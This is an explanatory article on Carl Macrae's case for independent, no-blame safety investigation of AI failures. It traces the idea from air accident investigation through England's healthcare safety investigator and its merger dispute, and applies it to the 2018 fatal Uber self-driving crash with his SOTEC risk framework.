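# Carl Macrae's proposals for independent safety investigation of AI incidents

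## What does Carl Macrae propose, and where did the idea come from?

Carl Macrae is a professor of organisational behaviour and psychology at the University of Nottingham who studies how organisations learn when things go wrong. He proposes that when an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, independent experts should investigate the failure as accident investigators would an air crash. They would examine the whole system around the AI, publish their findings and leave questions of guilt to others. Macrae took the idea from aviation and applied it first to English healthcare, where it helped bring about a new national body, and then to AI.

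A safety investigation here examines why something went wrong in order to prevent a repeat, not to decide guilt, liability or compensation. An investigator is independent if it controls its own findings and does not run, fund, regulate or sell what it investigates. "No-blame" means that the investigation itself does not assign fault, though courts, regulators and employers still can through separate processes.

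### Airline safety and *Close Calls*

Macrae is an applied psychologist who has worked mainly on healthcare and aviation, according to *Professor Carl Macrae*, a speaker biography from TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator. His book *Close Calls* (2014) is about the people who look after safety inside airlines. He did the fieldwork in five large airlines and two air safety agencies in the UK and Australia, as the risk researcher John Downer (2017) notes in a *Book Review*.

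Most of these investigators never see a crash site. They read reports of small mishaps, such as a pilot confused over a radio call sign, wrong data typed into a flight computer, or a tool missing from the hangar. In *The invisible work of risk management*, a 2014 summary of the book for the magazine Risk and Regulation, Macrae says that a medium-sized or large airline may collect tens of thousands of these reports a year. Many reveal nothing dangerous, and the hard part is telling which ones do. He found that the investigators had little faith in the standard tools for scoring severity and likelihood. Instead, they asked how well the organisation understood and controlled the work involved in each mishap. When they found a gap in the company's knowledge, they deliberately exaggerated it and put questions about it to people across the company so that they would start looking into it too.

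The investigators treated a small error as possible evidence about the organisation, not only about the person who made it. Macrae took the same approach when he moved on to hospitals and then to AI.

### How an air accident investigation runs

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) dates from 1915. According to its *How we investigate* (2018), it receives 500 to 700 notifications a year and sends a team out only 30 to 40 times. It handles more than 200 other cases by correspondence. For a light aircraft with no serious injuries, that can mean one short questionnaire for the pilot.

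When a team does go, it has at least two inspectors, drawn from specialists in operations, engineering, recorded data and human factors (the study of how people perceive, decide and work together). They spend two to seven days at the site, where they record the wreckage and ground marks, take fuel samples, talk to witnesses while memories are fresh, and collect flight recorders, training files and maintenance logs. Inspectors can call witnesses and require them to hand over evidence, according to the AAIB's guidance for witnesses, *The Investigation of Accidents or Incidents to Aircraft* (2019).

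The wreckage then usually goes to a hangar at Farnborough, where staff lay it out and examine it. They may also test the metal, run simulator sessions or commission test flights. The human factors inspector considers the organisations behind the pilots as well as the pilots themselves, including decisions made long before the flight. The work takes months for a light aircraft and can take more than a year for a major accident. If the team finds something urgent, the AAIB publishes a special bulletin straight away.

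Before publication, the AAIB sends a confidential draft to the states involved and to anyone whose reputation the report may affect. Recipients have 28 days to comment. Most reports on field investigations come out within 12 months of the accident.

Nobody has to follow the recommendations made at the end of an investigation. The law requires only that the recipient reply within 90 days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing, as the AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018) explains. The AAIB then has 60 days to grade the reply as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate, and it publishes both the reply and the grade. Even so, the AAIB credits the 31 recommendations it made after the 1989 Kegworth crash with improvements in pilot training, crew communication and the ability of aircraft to protect people in a crash.

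A police inquiry into the same accident would run separately. Keith Conradi, then chief inspector of air accidents, told MPs in the Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that the AAIB tends to interview the pilot first and keeps that interview confidential. If the judicial authorities want the pilot's account, they have to conduct their own interview. Prosecutions can follow, but prosecutors must build their own case.

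The AAIB is also completely separate from the aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, and its chief inspector answers directly to the Transport Secretary. This separation matters because a regulator writes rules and checks whether people keep them, so its own rules or inattention may be among the causes of an accident. But the AAIB still depends on the Department for Transport, which Conradi told the MPs provides his branch's "pay and rations", though the branch also regularly sends the department safety recommendations. He and his colleagues had discussed whether an arm's-length body would look better.

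A public inquiry can be as independent and thorough as the AAIB, but ministers set it up for a single disaster and it ends when it reports, whereas the AAIB is permanent. Macrae's campaign began with this difference.

### The 2014 proposal and the road to HSIB

In a blog for the Health Foundation, the charity that funded his fellowship, Macrae compared how aviation and the NHS responded to safety failures. In early 2013, the NHS was waiting for the report of the Francis inquiry, a public inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital that had taken two and a half years. That same winter, airlines had grounded every Boeing 787 in the world after a battery fire on one aircraft and odd battery readings on another, although nobody had been hurt. An investigator was already working on the Boeing case because aviation has a permanent one. In a companion article for the Health Service Journal,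 Macrae pointed out that the failures at Stafford had begun to build up eight years before the NHS understood their full extent.

He acknowledged that hospitals, regulators, professional bodies and the commissioners who buy care already carried out thousands of NHS investigations a year. But each organisation examined only part of the problem, and the one in charge had often designed, bought or regulated the care in question.

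Macrae and the psychologist Charles Vincent turned this into a formal proposal in "Learning from failure", a paper published in the Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine in October 2014. In a passage the Health Foundation later quoted, they described the existing arrangements as "a smorgasbord of approaches" with little consistency or logic behind them. In Medical Xpress' *Independent safety investigation needed in the NHS* (2014), a press notice for the paper, Macrae added that each inquiry has to invent its methods afresh and that its team breaks up on publication, so nobody is left to check whether anyone acted on the findings.

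Macrae and Vincent asked for an independent, permanent body with a lean staff and a fairly small budget. It would be ready to start an investigation within hours, work openly, and monitor what became of its recommendations, for years if necessary. This monitoring would have gone further than British aviation's did at the time. Conradi told MPs a few months later that once the AAIB had assessed a reply to a recommendation, it left the industry to carry out the promised actions. The AAIB began monitoring those actions only in 2019.

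Parliament picked the proposal up quickly:

- In February 2015 the Commons Public Administration Select Committee held hearings on how the NHS investigates clinical failures, with Macrae as its adviser.
- On 27 March 2015 the committee called for a national, independent patient safety investigation body, as UK Parliament's *New independent investigator of clinical accidents needed, say Committee* (2015) records.
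- In July 2015 the government published its response, the Department of Health's *Learning not blaming* (2015). It accepted the recommendation.
- In May 2016 an expert group, with both Macrae and Conradi among its members, advised on the design. The HSIB Expert Advisory Group's *Report of the Expert Advisory Group* wanted the new body's independence written into primary legislation, and its investigations to seek causes and not apportion blame or liability.
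- In April 2017 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in England, with Conradi as its head.

The University of Nottingham (2023) says that Macrae's research prompted the parliamentary inquiry, and the Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) supports this. On 25 February 2015, the committee's chair, Bernard Jenkin, told the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, that the Macrae and Vincent paper had prompted the inquiry and that the committee had appointed Macrae to advise it. Jenkin added that the MPs were not there to champion the proposal and might well reach a different conclusion.

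However, several other people wanted something similar when Macrae and Vincent supplied their worked-out design. Jenkin also traced the inquiry to the caseload of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which clinical complaints had come to dominate. Mike Durkin, the director of patient safety at NHS England, had told the committee three weeks earlier that his organisation was already piloting its own investigation branch.

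The obvious objection at the hearings was the number of NHS incidents. Conradi's branch ran about 300 investigations a year, only around 50 of them significant, whereas Hunt put serious incidents in the NHS at about 30,000 a year. He also worried that a central investigator would let hospitals feel that finding out what went wrong was no longer their job. Jenkin replied that the volume looked less daunting once somebody had decided which cases to investigate and how. HSIB took that approach and investigated only the most serious risks.

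The NHS safety investigator was not fully independent at first, because the government placed it under NHS Improvement, a regulator. Macrae and Vincent objected before it opened. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *New NHS safety investigator must become fully independent body* (2017), they called for a law to make it independent, which did not happen until October 2023.

Macrae took a part-time advisory post at HSIB while it was being set up, and in 2021 he became national adviser on patient safety to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects health and care providers in England. He has therefore worked with both an investigation body and a regulator, but he also helped to build the healthcare model that he assesses.

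### Carrying the idea to AI

Macrae's first full statement on AI, *Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2019), responded to a review by Challen and colleagues, which listed the technical hazards of machine learning in clinics. These included software trained on data that does not match the patients it is used on, predictions that nobody can explain, and staff who trust the output too much. Macrae accepted the list but said it covered only part of the problem. He called AI risk sociotechnical, meaning that it arises from the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

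If a diagnostic program "errs on the side of caution", somebody decided how many false alarms were acceptable to avoid one missed disease. Macrae wants to know who decided, on what evidence, and whether the balance suits the clinic that will use the program. Another program might hand a case back to the doctor whenever its result is uncertain, which engineers would call failing safe. This is safe only if the doctor can still do the job, and a doctor who has left such cases to the software for years may have lost the skill. Macrae compares this to Air France flight 447, which was lost over the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected in level cruise. The crew had little experience of recovering an aircraft by hand at high altitude.

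Macrae argues that investigators can study an AI incident even if the neural network involved is opaque. When a clinician makes a mistake, investigators ask what information was available, what training the clinician had, what constrained the decision and who was checking it. They do this without examining the clinician's neurons. They could ask similar questions about an AI system by examining its requirements, its training data and its designers' choices.

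This is a good argument, but Macrae himself says that it depends on developers having documented all of it in a form that others can audit. He also grants that some kinds of machine learning may remain too opaque for safety-critical work. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an investigator can ask a doctor what she was thinking and get a useful answer, but can't do the same with a diagnostic classifier.

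Macrae asked for rigorous testing before any use on patients, and for published safety cases, which are documents explaining how a developer has managed the risks, with supporting evidence. He wanted AI systems to carry an equivalent of an airliner's "black box" recorder. He also wanted changes to rules and institutions so that people could share and investigate information about failures. He did not yet ask for an AI version of the AAIB.

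He came closer in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), a short essay that uses two professions to represent opposite ways of dealing with AI that goes wrong. Blade Runners, from Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, hunt down and destroy rogue humanoid machines. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, so called because they kick through the wreckage. Macrae contrasts the two on four points.

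A Blade Runner's task is to find the one deviant individual or component, disable it and remove it. Tin kickers assume that the risk lies in the system, and they trace what went wrong at every level, from the technology up to the regulator.

Tin kickers investigate only to learn and do not attribute liability or blame, whereas a Blade Runner seeks retribution for what has already happened. Macrae keeps accountability but makes it forward-looking, so that organisations answer for making the improvements that will prevent the next failure.

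Blade Runners and tin kickers also treat compliance differently. A Blade Runner checks whether behaviour broke a set standard, while tin kickers want to know how the work is really done. Behaviour that seems deviant may have been a sensible adaptation to the pressures and constraints of the moment, and an investigator who only establishes that a rule was broken will not find out why people were breaking it.

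Finally, a Blade Runner works in secret, while tin kickers involve everyone with a stake in the failure. These people help explain the failure and develop recommendations, but the investigators make the final decisions on both.

That final contrast is less clear-cut in practice than in the essay. In 2015, Jenkin asked Conradi where the transparency was if the AAIB does everything in secret. Conradi answered that everyone involved can comment on the report, which is then made public. Air accident investigators keep interviews and drafts confidential so that they can publish a fuller account at the end. Macrae calls the approach "participatory", which describes it better than "open" would.

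Macrae says that Blade Runner thinking already happens in the real world, and gives two examples. One is the habit of blaming the human operator when a complex AI system fails. He cites Uber, which in 2016 blamed human drivers after its self-driving cars committed traffic offences, and the later criminal charge against the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. The other is the many ethics guidelines for AI, which he reads as treating accountability as deciding afterwards who was responsible.

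The first example is much stronger, although in the film the hunter goes after the machine, while here the human takes the blame. Ethics guidelines are a poor match for a covert assassin because organisations publish them and they don't remove anyone. Neither example shows the secrecy that Macrae lists among the Blade Runner's four traits. The image works better as a warning about blame than as a description of how people governed AI in 2021.

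Macrae adds that accident investigators, or "tin kickers", have already started on AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, had examined crashes involving self-driving and partly automated cars. By his account, Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that followed a fatal crash in 2016, and Uber promised a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years. He takes these discouraging responses as a sign of how urgent the work is, not that it cannot succeed. They could equally suggest that investigators who can only recommend changes need an industry willing to listen, and aviation took decades to become one.

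The three-page essay appeared in the journal AI & Society. In it, Macrae does not propose a particular agency, budget, set of legal powers or threshold for opening an investigation. His longer paper, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), sets out how to analyse a failure, with the fatal Uber crash as its main case.

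## Why independence and no blame, and what happened when the NHS tried them?

Macrae's two main rules for an AI investigator are that it should be independent and should not assign blame. He first defended both in healthcare, and some evidence of how they work in practice comes from HSIB and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which replaced it in October 2023. In 2025 and 2026 the government tried to merge HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care in England, and the plan led to a dispute about the value of independence.

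### Why a regulator should not investigate itself

Macrae's case for independent investigation in healthcare is the same as the case for separating air accident investigators from the aviation regulator. If a regulator investigated a failure it had helped cause, its staff would have to criticise their own employer, and readers would have good reason to doubt a report that cleared the regulator. So the investigator has to be separate from every organisation it might need to examine.

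In May 2026 Macrae told the Commons Health and Social Care Committee that HSSIB can examine everyone in the system, including the CQC and the health department, and that people tend to overlook this part of its job, according to UK Parliament's transcript. He added that people who work for regulators also need somewhere to speak freely, since they may notice gaps between organisations that nobody on a ward can see.

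Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, gave the same hearing a more practical definition of independence. She said HSSIB must be able to choose what it investigates, nobody must be able to stop it, and it must be free to send recommendations to any part of the system. Even now its independence is limited, because the health department sponsors it and the Health Secretary can direct it to investigate something, though ministers have seldom used that power.

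Macrae applied the same rule to HSIB. An early draft of the law would have let HSIB delegate its powers to NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. He objected because HSIB would then have accredited organisations it also had to investigate.

### Why people need to speak without fear

The argument for no blame starts with the risk that people who fear punishment will withhold what investigators need to know. Records may show that a nurse skipped a check, but perhaps only the nurse can explain that the ward was two people short and that everyone skipped it on busy nights. If she thinks she could lose her job for explaining this, she will keep it to herself. The hospital may then discipline her without changing conditions on the ward.

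Macrae made this case in *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning*, while he was working at HSIB and Parliament was examining the draft law. He pointed out that only 45% of NHS staff in a 2017 survey believed their organisation treated people fairly after a safety incident. He argued that staff would answer like defendants if they came to see HSIB's investigators as gathering evidence for the prosecution.

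His most striking evidence comes from American aviation. The US regulator had promised not to prosecute pilots over their reports of "level busts", in which an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. When the regulator withdrew that promise in 1972, reporting collapsed.

This is good evidence that people report less when reporting is dangerous. It doesn't show that flying became less safe, and it concerns pilots volunteering reports, not witnesses answering questions after a death. It also complicates the case for separation, because pilots were evidently willing to report to a regulator while they trusted its promise. But the regulator could withdraw that promise at any time, which is a reason to put such a promise into law.

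Cooperation can be compulsory even when investigations don't assign blame. Macrae wanted much stronger duties to take part in investigations, and noted that refusing is an offence in other industries. HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand documents.

### How safe space works in law

The Health and Care Act 2022 created HSSIB and gave it a legal safe space. Under the basic rule in the Bill, neither HSSIB nor anyone connected with it could disclose protected material. Protected material covers what investigators gather, such as interviews, but not information that is already lawfully public. The police and regulators can still question the same people separately, as they can after an air accident.

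The Bill also contained five exceptions, which Quick (2022), in *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, describes:

- HSSIB could disclose material when it needed to do so for its own investigations.
- It could use material against people who obstructed or misled it, or who leaked protected material.
- It could warn someone in a position to act, such as an employer, about a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public.
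- The High Court could order disclosure if the interests of justice outweighed the damage to safety and to people's willingness to speak.
- Coroners could request material, and could ask the High Court for permission to disclose it further.

Quick's list is a guide to the design of the safe space provisions but not to their final wording, because Parliament amended them shortly after his article appeared. In *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022* (2022), the MP Philippa Whitford thanks ministers for accepting the change and calls it critical "that the safe space is safe".

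Benneyworth told the 2026 hearing that she can release material where there is criminal liability or a significant regulatory breach. She and her staff discuss doing so fairly often, but they set a very high threshold for it.

Macrae reminded the MPs that a court had already tested the protection aviation gives to what people tell accident investigators. After an aircraft crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for access to these accounts. The court refused, because disclosure would deter others from speaking to investigators.

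### What safe space may cost families

Quick, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, supports an independent investigator that does not punish people, but he thinks safe space is wrong. English healthcare organisations have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. When care causes significant harm, they must tell the patient or family, give a truthful account and apologise. Quick thinks candour means explaining both what happened and why.

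Under the Bill, HSSIB would give families the relevant information about the patient's care and withhold everything else. Quick expected the withheld material to include the explanations of what happened, because they usually concern staffing, equipment and decisions among clinicians. Parliament rejected an amendment that would have let HSSIB share protected material with families in confidence.

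Macrae answers that families lose nothing they already had. Hospitals still have a duty of candour to them, families can still go to court, and the investigator must publish a thorough report. Only the raw evidence stays private, and without safe space much of it would never come out. Quick concedes part of this, since the ban on disclosure applies to HSSIB, not to the hospital.

But Macrae's answer relies on hospitals being candid, and they often aren't. Quick cites a review of severe birth injuries that trusts had reported to the NHS's litigation authority. Only 77% of the trusts had told the families, and they had invited only 30% of families to take part in the investigation. Jeremy Hunt, who introduced the duty when he was Health Secretary, told the 2026 hearing that hospital lawyers still advise trusts to say nothing. A family in that position may know that investigators have heard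 a fuller account but be unable to get it.

Quick would accept a narrower protection that would keep the evidence out of disciplinary proceedings but let families have it. That would be fairer to families, but it might not reassure clinicians, who could reasonably expect that what a family learns will reach a lawyer.

Quick also doubts that safe space makes care safer. Reviews of NHS incident reporting have found little sign that it improved safety, so he sees no reason to assume that franker interviews will do better. He thinks the comparison with aviation is weak because airline staff mostly report near misses, which are much easier to admit than injuring a patient. If the exceptions frighten staff anyway, families will have given up access without any benefit.

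Benneyworth, the head of HSSIB, said that staff often tell her investigators things they would not tell a regulator, and that many organisations ask HSSIB to visit when it opens an investigation. If she is right, people do trust the protection. But she is describing her own organisation, and trust in the interviews does not show that patients are safer as a result.

Mary Dixon-Woods directs THIS Institute, the Cambridge research centre where Macrae also holds a post. In a talk to MPs and peers, which Clark reports in *Mary Dixon-Woods calls for fresh thinking on patient safety*, she argued that the safety movement needs to rethink its approach. The "no-blame" mantra grew out of the idea that good people in bad systems make unintended errors. But by THIS Institute's account, she said that some of the biggest scandals involved individuals or teams whose behaviour was transgressive. A safety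 framework built around honest error can fail to scrutinise such people.

The legal reply to Dixon-Woods is that no-blame investigations run alongside the police and professional regulators, and that HSSIB can disclose evidence of a crime. But the power to disclose helps only once investigators suspect deliberate misconduct. Dixon-Woods' concern is that investigators trained to look for faults in the system may not suspect it.

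### What HSIB's early years were like

Crompton, Waring and colleagues interviewed 33 people about HSIB between June 2019 and February 2021 for *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* (2024). Nineteen worked at HSIB, and the other 14 included people from NHS organisations that had been through an investigation. The study is not independent by Macrae's own standard, because he and Benneyworth were two of its five authors and HSIB's leaders helped to design it. Its findings are still unflattering to HSIB.

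Independence caused the least trouble. The researchers found no significant concerns about HSIB's freedom to choose and carry out its national investigations, although it was still part of the NHS at the time. One investigator said that hospital staff relaxed when they learned that investigators were not from a regulator.

HSIB's difficulty was getting anything changed after an investigation. Several outsiders could not see how it connected with the organisations that run and improve care. Nobody was clearly responsible for checking whether its recommendations were carried out, and interviewees felt that only organisations with "teeth" could ensure that recommendations were followed.

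HSIB also struggled to choose its cases. Each national investigation began with a "reference event", a single incident that was supposed to illustrate a wider problem, but staff were not always sure that it did. One wanted a better justification for choosing an event than that it had seemed interesting or serious, and some described going from one incident to a national lesson as a matter of "hunches". HSIB later gave its data analysts a larger role in selecting cases and set up a panel of clinical and safety specialists to examine proposed ones.

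HSIB had no standard method either. Investigators picked techniques from what some called a "tool-bag", often choosing those they had used in previous jobs. A participant at one site recalled that HSIB staff came to a meeting, asked for some documents by email and did nothing more. One investigator opposed publishing a standard model because critics could then say that another model would have produced a different result, although they could say the same about an unwritten method.

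For a while, HSIB assigned each new case to the next lead investigator in the queue, regardless of expertise. Former NHS staff, who knew the hospitals, clashed with recruits from transport and the military, who knew how to investigate.

Crompton and colleagues did not track the effects of individual investigations, and they left out HSIB's separate maternity programme. HSIB and its successor have also changed a good deal since the interviews. After a critical review of its culture in 2022, HSIB worked on a standard process, matched staff to cases and began choosing topics from several sources of evidence.

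The paper's broader conclusion is in tension with Macrae's campaign. The paper suggests that HSIB's designers might have done better to study earlier inspectors and inquiries within healthcare than accident investigators in other industries. It questions the appeal of a "copy-and-paste" approach to methods designed for entirely different settings.

HSSIB still has only about 50 staff. Benneyworth told MPs that it had made 37 recommendations in its investigations between its launch and the end of March 2026, all to national organisations. By her account, one recommendation, about aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), is saving 300 lives a year. HSSIB's *Building a safer future for patients* also credits its investigations with influencing the Mental Health Act 2025 and with a new requirement for continuity of care in the GP contract. These results are more impressive than the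 early interviews suggested, but they come from HSSIB's own account of its influence.

Hunt, who set up HSIB, gave a "mixed" verdict at the hearing. He had found some of the early reports woolly. He thought safe space now worked very well. The big failure, in his view, was that the NHS often did very little about the recommendations it received.

### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

Penny Dash, who reviewed patient safety for the government, saw the same failure but proposed a different remedy. Her report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), counted about 40 organisations with a formal role in the quality of care, excluding the CQC and those that fund or provide care. NHS trusts were also carrying out up to 3,000 of their own safety investigations a year. Over three decades, 30 public inquiries had produced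 more than 1,400 recommendations. Most recommendations to the NHS came with no estimate of what they would cost or achieve.

Dash wanted to merge overlapping functions, including investigations. She concluded that the CQC should house functions that need independence, and that HSSIB's work should move there. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, welcomed her acknowledgement that safety oversight had become more complex.

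Dash's evidence of clutter is convincing, but HSSIB was a small part of that clutter. She also said that HSSIB had drifted from specific cases of severe harm into broader, systemic recommendations. That is doubtful, because Macrae and Vincent had wanted a systemic investigator from the start, and HSIB always meant its reference events to lead to national lessons.

The government accepted the recommendation and put the merger into its Health Bill. The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), published that May, argued that providers would hear safety recommendations more clearly if they came from the regulator. Investigators would work in a separate unit, safe space would continue, and other CQC staff would not see protected material unless a legal exception applied. The transfer would wait until the CQC had recovered from its own problems. In a July debate,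 the health minister Karin Smyth told MPs that isolation had undermined HSSIB's effectiveness (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*, 2026).

This was a serious answer to the complaint about a lack of enforcement power. An investigator that only recommends changes can't threaten a hospital with sanctions, as a regulator can.

Macrae had objected in August 2025, a month after Dash reported, in an article called "Failing to learn". He warned in its subtitle that the NHS was losing its capacity for system-wide safety investigation. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) notes that NHS patient safety managers had similar concerns. They feared conflicts of interest and doubted that staff would keep trusting safe space inside a regulator.

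At the May 2026 hearing, Macrae said he found it very hard to imagine any legislation that would make the merger work. One part of the CQC would investigate another, and the two might fight over the evidence. He also expected the National Quality Board, led by the heads of the organisations under investigation, to direct the new unit. Caroline Johnson, the opposition's health spokesperson, later told MPs that the government, in its impact assessment, expected the Health Secretary to direct the "vast majority" of investigation topics. If so, the unit would have lost the first freedom on Benneyworth's list.

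Hunt gave the hearing the example of a midwife who tells investigators in confidence about something that went wrong, which turns out to be a breach of regulations. The CQC's regulatory side might then be legally obliged to use what she said. Even if Parliament changed the law to prevent this, the midwife might not trust the protection, and might keep quiet for fear that the CQC would shut her unit.

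The CQC itself told the committee in written evidence that it had yet to determine whether any arrangement could completely resolve the conflict, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. Its investigators would know about risks that its inspectors did not know about and could not act on. Its board would be accountable for a unit that it could not fully oversee. Patient Safety Learning describes a CQC scenario in which its regulatory arm tries to have an investigation report admitted as evidence in court and its investigative arm opposes this.

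Benneyworth was less absolute than Macrae. She pointed out that Healthwatch England, the national patients' champion, had its own board and identity inside the CQC, and thought HSSIB could learn from that. But she said a CQC email address alone would change how people spoke to her staff.

Macrae probably goes too far in ruling out any legal solution to the confidentiality problem. Parliament can forbid one part of an organisation to share evidence with another, and the Bill would have done so. But persuading a frightened midwife that the rule will be followed is much harder. A confidentiality rule also doesn't help investigators who need to criticise their own employer, which was Macrae's original reason for independence.

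The government dropped the merger plan in October 2026, about a week after the Bill's second reading in the House of Lords. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to reflect "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation". Within days the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, also abandoned a plan to abolish Healthwatch England, after an outcry from across the political spectrum (Patient Safety Learning, *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry*, 2026). The merger's critics may have succeeded partly because ministers were retreating from more than one unpopular abolition.

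The Bill was still in committee in the House of Lords on 17 November, according to Just Fair's *Why the Health Bill matters for the right to health* (2026). Dash and Hunt both identified that the NHS receives far more recommendations than it acts on, and keeping HSSIB separate does not solve that problem. Hunt suggested to the committee that the National Quality Board be put under a legal duty, so that within six months of any recommendation the NHS would have to decide whether to carry it out and, if so, who would do it and by when.

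## How would an AI failure be investigated?

Macrae's most detailed answer comes from a case the NTSB had already investigated. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported 20 months later. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, which first appeared online in November 2021, Macrae reexamined the public evidence to identify the kinds of risk an AI investigator should look for.

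### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. It was dark, but the street lights were on and the road was dry. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's own data:

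| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds before | The classification switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object. |
| 2.6 seconds before | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path. |
| 1.5 seconds before | She becomes "other" again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
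| 1.2 seconds before | She becomes a bicycle again, directly in the car's path. The software registers an emergency and starts a built-in one-second delay. |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel. |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes. |

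Every time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions, so it could not determine that Herzberg was moving across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though its operators routinely encountered people doing this and Uber trained them to watch for it.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. Uber had also set the software to brake hard only if this would avoid a collision. By the time the delay ended, a collision was unavoidable, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. According to a police calculation that Macrae cites, Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car.

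### What blaming the operator would miss

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet used for logging events, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

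If Uber had dismissed the operator, her replacement would have had the same job of watching a car that mostly drove itself. People in that position tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it seldom checked the video from the cameras that faced its operators, and the NTSB found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's footage.

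Uber put two operators in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut the number to one. This removed the person most likely to notice if the other operator was watching television. Uber said the new tablet had made the work simpler and that the change let it run more cars.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash.

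Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager, formal safety plan or safety management system (an organised way of finding and controlling risks). Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with an operator inside.

Macrae also cites press reports about the pressure to launch. Uber reportedly wanted a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017, it set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it disabled emergency braking in its software. Uber said it did this because sudden manoeuvres could surprise other road users. If the reports are right, disabling emergency braking was as much a management decision as an engineering one, and an inquiry that looked only at the operator would not have uncovered it.

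In its official summary, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. By law the NTSB does not assign fault, but Insurance Journal's headline *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) suggests how easily people read such a finding as blame.

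### Sorting the causes with SOTEC

Macrae avoids ranking the causes. He collected 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven that Uber had written or commissioned, and 23 press reports. He labelled everything in them that seemed relevant to the crash, merged similar labels into broader patterns, and compared the patterns with existing theories of accidents. He ended up with 24 patterns in five domains, whose initials spell SOTEC:

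- Structural risks come from the way parts of a system depend on one another. In a "failure cascade", one failure sets off the next. The changing labels kept the software from predicting Herzberg's path, which in turn kept the car from braking early.
- Organisational risks come from how people manage and supervise the work. Macrae calls the loss of the second operator "supervisory degradation" and Arizona's lack of rules a "regulatory void".
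- Technological risks come from what the machine can and cannot do. "Hazard masking" covers the discarded tracking history, which made Herzberg look like a new object each time her label changed.
- Epistemic risks come from gaps in what people know. A company has a "learning lag" when its tests produce surprises faster than its staff can study them. Uber reportedly took days to review serious near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.
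- Cultural risks come from shared beliefs and habits. "Performative production" means chasing a figure that looks good in public, such as the number of miles driven autonomously, when it reveals little about safety.

Macrae concludes from the learning lag that a company should not operate an AI system faster than the company can learn from it. An Uber manager had reached the same view a few days before the crash and advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

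SOTEC's main use is to keep an investigation from ending too soon. Macrae gives the example of software that rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but those patients had better outcomes because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Someone who examined only the algorithm would have found it working correctly, even though a hospital that followed its advice might have sent vulnerable patients home.

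SOTEC is less useful for deciding what to fix first. The one-second delay is both a structural "disruption amplifier" and a technological example of "sensitivity smoothing", and the loss of the second operator appears in three domains. Macrae accepts this overlap and argues that the patterns reinforce one another. But a company with a limited budget needs to know which change would prevent the most harm, and it can't learn that from a list of 24 patterns.

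The evidence is also thin for a general theory. Macrae calls the framework "provisional" because it rests on a single case and some of the reporting was contested. The claims about commercial pressure and secrecy depend heavily on press interviews with Uber insiders. Macrae had no other company to compare with Uber, and other developers may have had ambitious deadlines and tired operators without killing anyone, so the crash cannot show which of the 24 patterns are dangerous and which are merely common.

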